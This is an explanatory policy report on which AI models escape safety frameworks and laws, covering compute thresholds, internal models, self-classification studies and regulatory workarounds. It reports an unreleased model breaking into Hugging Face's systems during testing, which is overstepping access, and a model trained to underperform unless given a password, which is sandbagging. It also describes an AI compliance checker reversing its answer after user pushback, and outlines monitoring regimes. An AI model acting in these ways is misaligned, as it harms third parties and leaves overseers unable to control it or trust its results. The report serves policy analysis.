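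An addendum can also report problems unrelated to frontier capabilities. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1, only a few pages long, reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. It also reported weak evidence from early measurements that GPT-5.1 Instant might do worse than the previous version at avoiding users' emotional dependence on it. GPT-4.1's first customers lacked this kind of information.

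Anthropic published an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. The model met neither of the triggers for a comprehensive assessment at the time, but Anthropic ran many of the tests anyway. A company can do more than its framework requires, so a model outside the coverage rule may still have been tested.

The newer legal framework explicitly allows lighter testing. OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed, to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It need not update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due within a month. The last exception saves work on a model about to be replaced, but the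 old model may stay in use after the new one arrives.

### Models that never come out

A deadline tied to release never applies to a model that a company keeps for its own staff. All three frameworks now partly address this. OpenAI's covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, but OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments". OpenAI's legal framework covers internal models "in some cases", where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

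Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed in public. This requirement covers, at a minimum, any model that does large-scale research entirely by itself. The deadline does not depend on when staff begin using the model.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The harm came during testing, so a requirement to finish an evaluation before release could not have prevented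 it.

OpenAI now requires every model at least as capable as one called Sol to be monitored during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The monitoring system checks all the text a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. According to Constantin, it adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to monitor only the models that need it, and it still has to estimate a model's capability to identify them.

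At about the same time, OpenAI found that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cited both events as evidence of growing risk. The company paused some training and said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given a model.

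In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It has since released Astra, but by early December it appeared not to have published the new framework. OpenAI did describe its practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. This is closer to what the Hugging Face incident required, because the safeguards begin before anyone decides to release the model.

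On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use stops strangers from misusing a model, but the model could still act on its own, with access to the company's code and computers. Outsiders would also have less chance to test the model and would depend even more on what the company chose to publish.

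### Specialised models

A laboratory may also make versions of its models for particular customers. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, a document it uses in training to explain how its Claude models should behave and why. The constitution applies only to the main models offered for general access. Anthropic says it has some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit the constitution, and that it will keep considering how to make them safe.

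Anthropic's constitution concerns how the company trains its models, not which models it evaluates, so it does not exempt any of them from safety testing. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said they had been through the same safety testing as its other models. It also said that they refuse less often when working with classified information. Refusal results from the public model may therefore not apply to the government version, even if the two are equally capable.

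The Responsible Scaling Policy does not make clear whether the Risk Reports must cover a model that Anthropic supplies only to government agencies. Their scope includes "publicly deployed" models and certain "internally deployed" ones. A model supplied only to agencies may fit neither category, because it is not available to the public and Anthropic's own staff are not its main users. Anthropic can include it voluntarily. If it does not, the agencies may know how the model performed in testing, while everyone else sees only the results for the general version.

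## Which models do compute and generality thresholds leave out?

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York defined frontier models mainly by training compute, which a company cannot change by describing its model differently. But a fixed threshold suits the models that existed when lawmakers chose it, and may not suit later ones. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below California's threshold. The laws also cover only models with a wide range of uses, so they can leave out a model that only designs proteins or genomes.

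### The EU's two figures

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech produces text, but the Commission does not count it as general-purpose because the model can do little else. The provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

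The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it places further duties on the provider. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

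The Act is unclear about whether its duties cover models that a company uses only internally. Most duties begin when the provider places a model on the EU market. A recital exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but under the same recital, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. Yet the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research and development before release. A laboratory that had an unreleased model write code for the next one could therefore cite the definition to argue that these duties do not apply, though the Commission could cite the recital in reply.

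### 10^26 in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases such a model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

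Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in each transparency report. SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test, so a company can limit what it must do by promising little in its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

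SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential. The state may therefore learn about a dangerous internal model long before the public does.

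New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. The act applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI.

| | EU, general-purpose model | EU, systemic risk | California | New York, as amended |
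|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^23, with a test of what the model generates | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Force of the number | Indicative | Presumption that either side can contest | Part of the definition | Part of the definition |
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Much as in California, but with incident reports due within 72 hours |
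| Models used only internally | Mostly outside | Unclear | Confidential summaries from large developers | Much as in California |

### A model between the two lines

Consider a language model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate its training compute. One uses the model's architecture. For an ordinary language model, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

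6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 8 × 10^25

The other method calculates the total from the hardware. If the company ran 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of their capacity, the chips performed 8 × 10^18 operations a second. After 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, the total would again be 8 × 10^25 operations.

This model's training compute is eight times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 20% below California's threshold for frontier models. A company that offered it in both places would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. In California, it would not count as a frontier model, so SB 53 would not require a transparency report. The law encourages but does not require developers to report safety incidents involving models below its threshold.

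If the company's next training run used another 2.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, and SB 53 would apply to the new version. The EU also adds up compute from different stages, and a recital to the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different totals under the two laws.

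### When a modified model has a new provider

Most companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1 × 10^25. A bank that fine-tuned this model on its own documents with 10^22 operations would be a thousand times below the threshold. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations for further training would become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

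Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so the company may not know the figure for the original model. In that case, the Commission uses the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk instead, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10^24. A modification that took 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore be above the line only if the original developer had kept its compute secret.

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). However much the developer adds, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue. Orrick also notes that the rule is only indicative and that a downstream company's duties cover only its modification.

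A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". That is fair to those businesses, but compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, so someone could remove most of the model's safeguards and stay far below the compute threshold.

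### Frontier models under 10^26

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. That makes it close to what SB 53 counts.

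Claude models below the threshold are therefore not frontier models in California, and SB 53 does not require transparency reports on them. "Most" implies that some models were above it, so Anthropic presumably still has to publish a framework, and it issues system cards regardless. But a rival that matched those Claude models without ever planning a training run above 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53, however large its revenue. Many of the models below California's threshold could still be above the EU's.

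These models can be so capable because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, such as better data, better training methods, and designs that use only part of the network for each token. Suppose that training a model to a certain level of hacking skill takes 3 × 10^26 operations this year, and that better methods cut that number to a third every year. Next year it will take 10^26, which is no longer above California's threshold. Two years after that, it will take about 1.1 × 10^25, and a year later it will fall below the EU's threshold too. The skill will still be just as dangerous, and many more companies will be able to afford to train a model that has it.

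Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work on each problem for longer. This takes compute when the model runs, but the thresholds count only training compute.

The disclosure also affects the argument about where to set the compute threshold. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers, and says it is about 100 times below the compute of leading models. Kaplan's figures came out four days after Sacks spoke. If a leading model took less than 10²⁶ operations, the proposed threshold is less than ten times below it. Sacks's concern about small companies is still reasonable, but a revenue test like California's could address it without raising the compute threshold.

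### Measuring what a model has learned

Kaplan was answering a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It would be 4 for a model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, and 2 for one that always gave it one half.

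Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss improves when training becomes more efficient. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought loss was "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

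OpenAI's figures show how large a change a measure of this kind can detect. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other indicators of capability did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's news report *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, and researchers disagree about why.

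Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. It also reports that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had called "not a frontier model", did better than o3 in pretraining but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores came from different test configurations, so small gaps may mean little.

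A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could create its own safety risks. Compute thresholds do count reinforcement learning, but they miss gains in efficiency. Laboratories also measure loss on different texts, so they would need a common test before one limit could apply to all of them.

Anthropic proposes combining measurements of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. These measurements indicate danger more directly than a count of operations,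 but they take more work and are easier to dispute, and a company cannot know most of the results before it trains the model.

### Models that design proteins and genomes

A specialised model can be outside these laws however much compute was used to train it. SB 53 covers only foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The AI Act also requires generality. This requirement makes sense because, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, a general model ends up in thousands of products whose uses its developer cannot foresee.

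The reasoning works less well for biology, where a model can be narrow and still dangerous. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released Evo 2 with partners in 2025. The model can predict the effects of mutations and write new genetic sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life, so the six-operations rule puts its training compute at about 2 × 10^24. That is more than twenty times the EU's figure for a general-purpose model, but Evo 2 produces DNA, not language, images or video. California's compute threshold is about 45 times higher than Evo 2's training compute, and the model might not count as a foundation model there anyway.

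The Commission's test is indicative, so a lawyer in the EU could argue that Evo 2 is general because it does many different things within biology. Evo 2's makers could reply by citing the AI Act's exemption for scientific research.

The United States briefly had a separate threshold for biological models. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have been well above the lower threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.

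Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed 375 biological models and reported in 2025 that only about 3% had any safeguards of their own. Many of the others probably need none, because they do harmless work such as predicting how a common protein folds. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations, assessed the risks of 57 leading tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025) and put 13 in the group that most needed action. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and change them.

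Evo 2 is one of the models with a safeguard. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data so that the model would be bad at designing them. But the weights are public, and researchers later showed that further training on viral sequences could restore some of the missing ability. A user still needs a laboratory and considerable skill to turn a sequence into an organism, which limits the danger from the model alone. General-purpose assistants can supply some of the necessary knowledge. Large AI laboratories test their assistants for this, but no compute threshold requires anyone to test the design model the assistant might use.

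### The case for counting operations

A company can estimate its training compute before training starts, as the calculation for the 8 × 10^25 model shows. It can then budget for review and hire evaluators while the model is still training. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and the company can dispute what the results mean. The Commission's spokesperson told The Stack that the compute criterion should be fairly easy for companies to apply.

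California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must favour definitions that developers can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is doubtful that people without access to a company's records can verify it. In a reply on backslashN's Shortform, the commenter Vladimir Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models began with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he lowered the estimate after Anthropic's statement. The public had to wait for the company to volunteer the figure, which an official with the training logs could determine directly.

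Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that compute should be used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should not be used alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. On this view, a threshold doesn't have to measure danger precisely. If it catches a harmless model, the company pays for an unnecessary evaluation. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the model may get no review from outside the company, and this mistake becomes more likely as training gets more efficient.

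How much it matters that a threshold leaves out a model depends on whether regulators can bring the model under the law later. In the EU, the Commission can designate the model individually or change the 10^25 figure by delegated act. California's department can only make recommendations, and the definition stays the same until the Legislature amends it. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the choice of which companies to cover will help shape how California manages AI risks for years.

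## Do organisations classify their own systems correctly?

No study appears to have measured how often companies and public bodies put their AI systems in the wrong legal category. Researchers would need a large sample of real systems, a reliable classification of each one, and the organisations' own classifications, which are usually private. A few small studies show that people who try in good faith to classify a system under the EU's AI Act often struggle and disagree. Records from New York City and the US government show that organisations often conclude that a rule doesn't apply to them, but the records rarely show whether the organisations were right.

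An organisation can choose the same wrong label by honest mistake or because it is convenient. The direction of the errors is one clue to the reason. Confused people will sometimes choose a category that is too strict, while an organisation that wants to avoid work will choose one that is too light. This is weak evidence in any single case, because an honest person in doubt may also prefer the label that means less work.

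### Engineers classify their own projects

The most detailed study of practitioners, *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), comes from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. The researchers built a web tool that asks users a series of questions based on the Act's classification rules, with definitions and examples that they can click to see. They tested it on employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff.

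Eleven employees each classified a real AI project while at least two members of the research team watched by screen share. One project looked for fights in video from trains, and another ran a building's heating and ventilation. Another 67 employees then used the tool alone. The researchers logged their clicks and gave them a questionnaire afterwards.

The term "safety component" repeatedly caused problems in the observed sessions. The AI Act defines it differently from EU machinery law, so an engineer who applied the machinery definition could choose the wrong category without noticing. Users also struggled to work out whether a product needed an outside conformity assessment, which depends on the details of 20 other pieces of EU legislation. Of the 67 people working alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about other EU legislation.

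Some mistakes probably put systems in too strict a category. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several people considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of its intended use. A company trying to escape the Act would be unlikely to make that mistake on purpose.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence more than accuracy. They saw people misclassify systems but did not report how often. Ten of the 11 observed employees answered a follow-up survey, and five agreed that they felt confident using the tool without help. The 46 people who did not report difficulty with particular questions may have answered correctly, or may have misunderstood something without realising it. Only about 9% of the solo users clicked for an expert's contact details, although users rated access to an expert very highly in the questionnaire.

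The results may not apply elsewhere. A small company without the tool might do worse, but people classifying systems today have more official guidance than these employees had. The researchers finished collecting data before February 2025, when the European Commission explained the definition of an AI system, and long before legislators amended the definition of a safety component.

### How often classifiers agree

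In 2023, the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act. It put 18% in the high-risk category and 42% outside it, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. So the share of high-risk systems in that sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. A company with an unclear case could choose the lighter category and reasonably defend that choice.

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately people classified AI systems and how far they agreed. They recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven with a legal background, and gave them short descriptions of eight AI systems. Four were obvious cases that the draft Act discussed, such as a spam filter, and four were cases that earlier researchers had found difficult. Each person classified four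 systems using the draft's text and the other four using a decision tree.

On the obvious cases, people gave 21 correct answers out of 32 (65.6%) with the text alone and 23 out of 32 (71.9%) with the tree, a difference too small to show that the tree helped. About a third of the answers were wrong, even though the researchers had chosen these cases for being obvious. With the text alone, people with a legal background did somewhat better, getting 10 of 14 right, compared with 11 of 18 for the others.

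To measure agreement, the researchers used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means everyone agrees, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers usually look for at least 0.8 and consider anything below 0.67 too low even for tentative conclusions.

| Cases | Text alone | With the decision tree |
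|---|---|---|
| Obvious, all participants | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Obvious, legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Obvious, no legal background | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Difficult, all participants | 0.23 | 0.09 |

None of these scores comes close to 0.67. The tree seems to have helped people without legal training agree on the obvious cases, but the group agreed less on the difficult ones when they used the tree than when they didn't. One difficult case was software that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push the driver to keep going. Some participants thought the draft banned it, and others thought it was high-risk.

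The participants had nothing to gain from a lighter category, so this much disagreement can arise without any strategic motive. But the sample was small, and the draft did not include the Article 6(3) filter. The final Act has clearer lists, but the filter gives providers another judgement to make.

### Asking a website for the answer

A small company without a lawyer may use an online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, including one that received an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The researchers found none that tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a result. A user who misunderstood "biometric identification" would get the wrong category without any warning.

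Some checkers were wrong. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban applies to police use in public places. A private company with such a system could continue only by inaccurately selecting "none of the practices mentioned".

Another checker, which ran on OpenAI's models, classified the same system as prohibited with GPT-4o and as high-risk, the correct answer, with GPT-5. In one conversation, a checker changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The new answer was better, but a checker might also change a correct answer if a user objected.

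Tao and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by leaving out facts, describing its system vaguely, or asking again until it gets the category it wants. It could then file a professional-looking report that an inspector would find hard to tell from an honest one. The researchers did not observe companies doing this.

They also collected 48 reports by running six invented scenarios through eight questionnaires. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word or phrase, and only four of the eight questionnaires determined whether the user was a provider or a deployer. They did not try to establish the correct legal answer for every report, so the study gives no overall error rate for the questionnaires.

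Gasiola and colleagues describe a similar danger, which they call "risk hacking". If providers can choose how to calculate a system's risk, they can choose a method that produces a low figure. This is a legal argument about incentives and, like the warning about checkers, is not evidence that anyone has done it.

### New York's missing audits

New York City has enforced its law on hiring software since July 2023, long enough to show what employers do when they decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

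The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that counted a software score for 40% of its decision and an interview for 60% would normally be outside the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the original proposal would have covered most such tools, and that some employers say theirs do not meet the final definition.

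In *Null Compliance* (2024), the main study of compliance, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 published audits, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted one, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have given its output too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have stopped using it. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law put some employers off the tools even though the city was not enforcing it. Some employers may also have broken the law by skipping the audit or not publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because the absence of an audit does not prove a breach.

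The published audits may also give too favourable a picture of the software. They report an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. *Null Compliance* found that nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers with worse results could also have decided that the law did not cover them. Somebody would need to see the unpublished results to tell which.

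In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to the vendor article *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city's consumer and worker protection department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These figures suggest that the city missed many potential problems, but they don't show how common violations are across the city or whether employers intended them.

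The department relied largely on complaints but received only two in two years. A rejected applicant is unlikely to complain about software that the employer never mentioned. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, staff directed only three to the right place. According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Employers that wrongly decided the law didn't apply to them would be in this group.

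The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive checks. A separate state audit found that the city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, and that some risk assessments are voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Which federal systems are "high-impact"?

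US federal agencies publish more about their own classifications than most companies do. In a 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directed agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal.

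The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding who qualifies for certain federal benefits. The agency using the system can still conclude for itself that a listed use does not meet the definition. If software only drafts a summary for a benefits official, for example, the agency might say that the official's own reading of the file is the principal basis for the decision.

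The published federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses across 41 agencies, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact and found that another 110, which had been presumed high-impact, were not. They therefore decided that about one in five of these 555 uses did not need the safeguards.

Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the inventory, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that many agencies justified such decisions by saying the AI was not the principal basis. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at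 all. That test would cover more systems, including some with very little influence, so agencies would have to spend more on safeguards.

The share of uses that agencies call high-impact varies enormously.

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
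| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Different missions explain part of the variation. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while most of NASA's uses are in research. NASA told FedScoop that it had identified three uses as potentially high-impact but decided after assessing them that they did not meet the criteria. The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain, although the department does a lot of research and administration as well as providing care. Even the FBI gave the label to only nine of its 27 law-enforcement uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

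In 2024, under the Biden administration's categories, agencies classed about 16% of uses as affecting rights or safety. The share fell to 12% in 2025, partly because the definition changed and partly because NASA increased its entries from 18 to 425 after a change in reporting. Without NASA, the 2025 figure would be about 14%.

Agencies had until early April 2026 to apply the safeguards to certain high-impact uses or stop using them. FedScoop found that several agencies altered their inventories around then, in some cases removing the high-impact label. The timing suggests that officials may have relabelled systems to avoid the work, but the deadline may also have made them read the definition properly for the first time. An outsider can't tell which without the agency's reasons for each change. Some agencies also don't keep the required identification number for each use, which makes an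 entry harder to follow if its name or description changes.

A system with the label may not have been reviewed. AI Analytics counts 45 of the 445 high-impact uses with established testing before deployment and 82 with testing in progress. The entries for the other 318 have no information on testing. Only 16 of the 445 list an established appeal process. An agency that left an entry blank may still have done the work, but the public cannot check.

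The inventory also excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain common commercial products without listing each use, unless they determine that a use is high-impact. This avoids thousands of entries for spelling checkers and meeting notes. But if an agency wrongly decides that its use of a commercial chatbot is not high-impact, the public may never see an individual entry to question.

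Earlier inventories contained mistakes that had no obvious benefit for the agencies. Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 20 agencies' inventories for 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15. Two agencies had listed uses they later decided were not AI, which looks more like confusion than an attempt to avoid review.

### A catalogue of possible workarounds

Yew and colleagues sort possible workarounds by whether they target the AI Act's scope, exemptions or categories. The table gives some of their examples, with precedents from other fields and their suggested remedies.

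| Target | What a company might do | Precedent elsewhere | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Surround a model with hand-written rules or human reviewers, then argue that the result is not an AI system | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to alter crops when the EU regulated genetic modification | Clarify that these combinations are covered |
| Exemptions | Do commercial work as "research", or release a model openly without what others need to use it | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | Specify what a developer must release to qualify as open source |
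| Categories | Report only the tests on which a model looks weak, or make it underperform | Volkswagen's software reduced emissions during tests | Use independent assessments and suitable standard tests |

Companies might also try to pass duties to one another. Microsoft has argued that under EU data protection law, a school, not Microsoft, was responsible for giving students information about their data. Under the AI Act, a provider could describe its product's purpose so narrowly that a customer who used it for anything else would become the provider and take on the duties. Yew and colleagues recommend technical standards and closer enforcement to limit such tactics, but accept that any written law will leave some loopholes.

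These are mostly hypotheses, not observed conduct under the Act, and some of the analogies behind them fit better than others. The seed producers used a different technique that the rules did not cover, but Volkswagen's cheating was illegal and so was not avoision. For deliberate underperformance, Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to do worse on a test unless the prompt contained a password. This shows that a developer could do the same, but not that any has done so to avoid regulation.

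Adding a human reviewer looks like a weak way to escape the Act, since its definition of an AI system covers recommendations as well as decisions. Labelling a system "research" is a more plausible way, because the same team may work on both experiments and products, and only the company may know when an experiment became a product.

The lack of observed cases is not reassuring, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so companies have had little to avoid. Even after that date, motives will be hard to judge from technical choices. For example, a customer that adapts a high-risk system might write new prompts instead of training the model further, then argue that it has not modified the system enough to take on the provider's duties. It could also have chosen prompts because they were cheaper. OpenAI's motive for calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" is similarly hard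 to judge, since the company had a technical reason for the label but also had less to publish because of it.

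## Does a system stay an assistant in use?

A product on the AI Act's high-risk list stays there even if a person has the final say, but California's rules on automated decisions and the Pentagon's treatment of targeting software both depend on that person's role. A system labeled an assistant can start making the decisions without anyone changing the label. The person may approve whatever the software suggests, customers may use it for something its maker never described, or the maker may let it act by itself.

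### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It causes errors of commission, when people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of commission are easier to study, because researchers can give people bad advice on purpose and count how many follow it.

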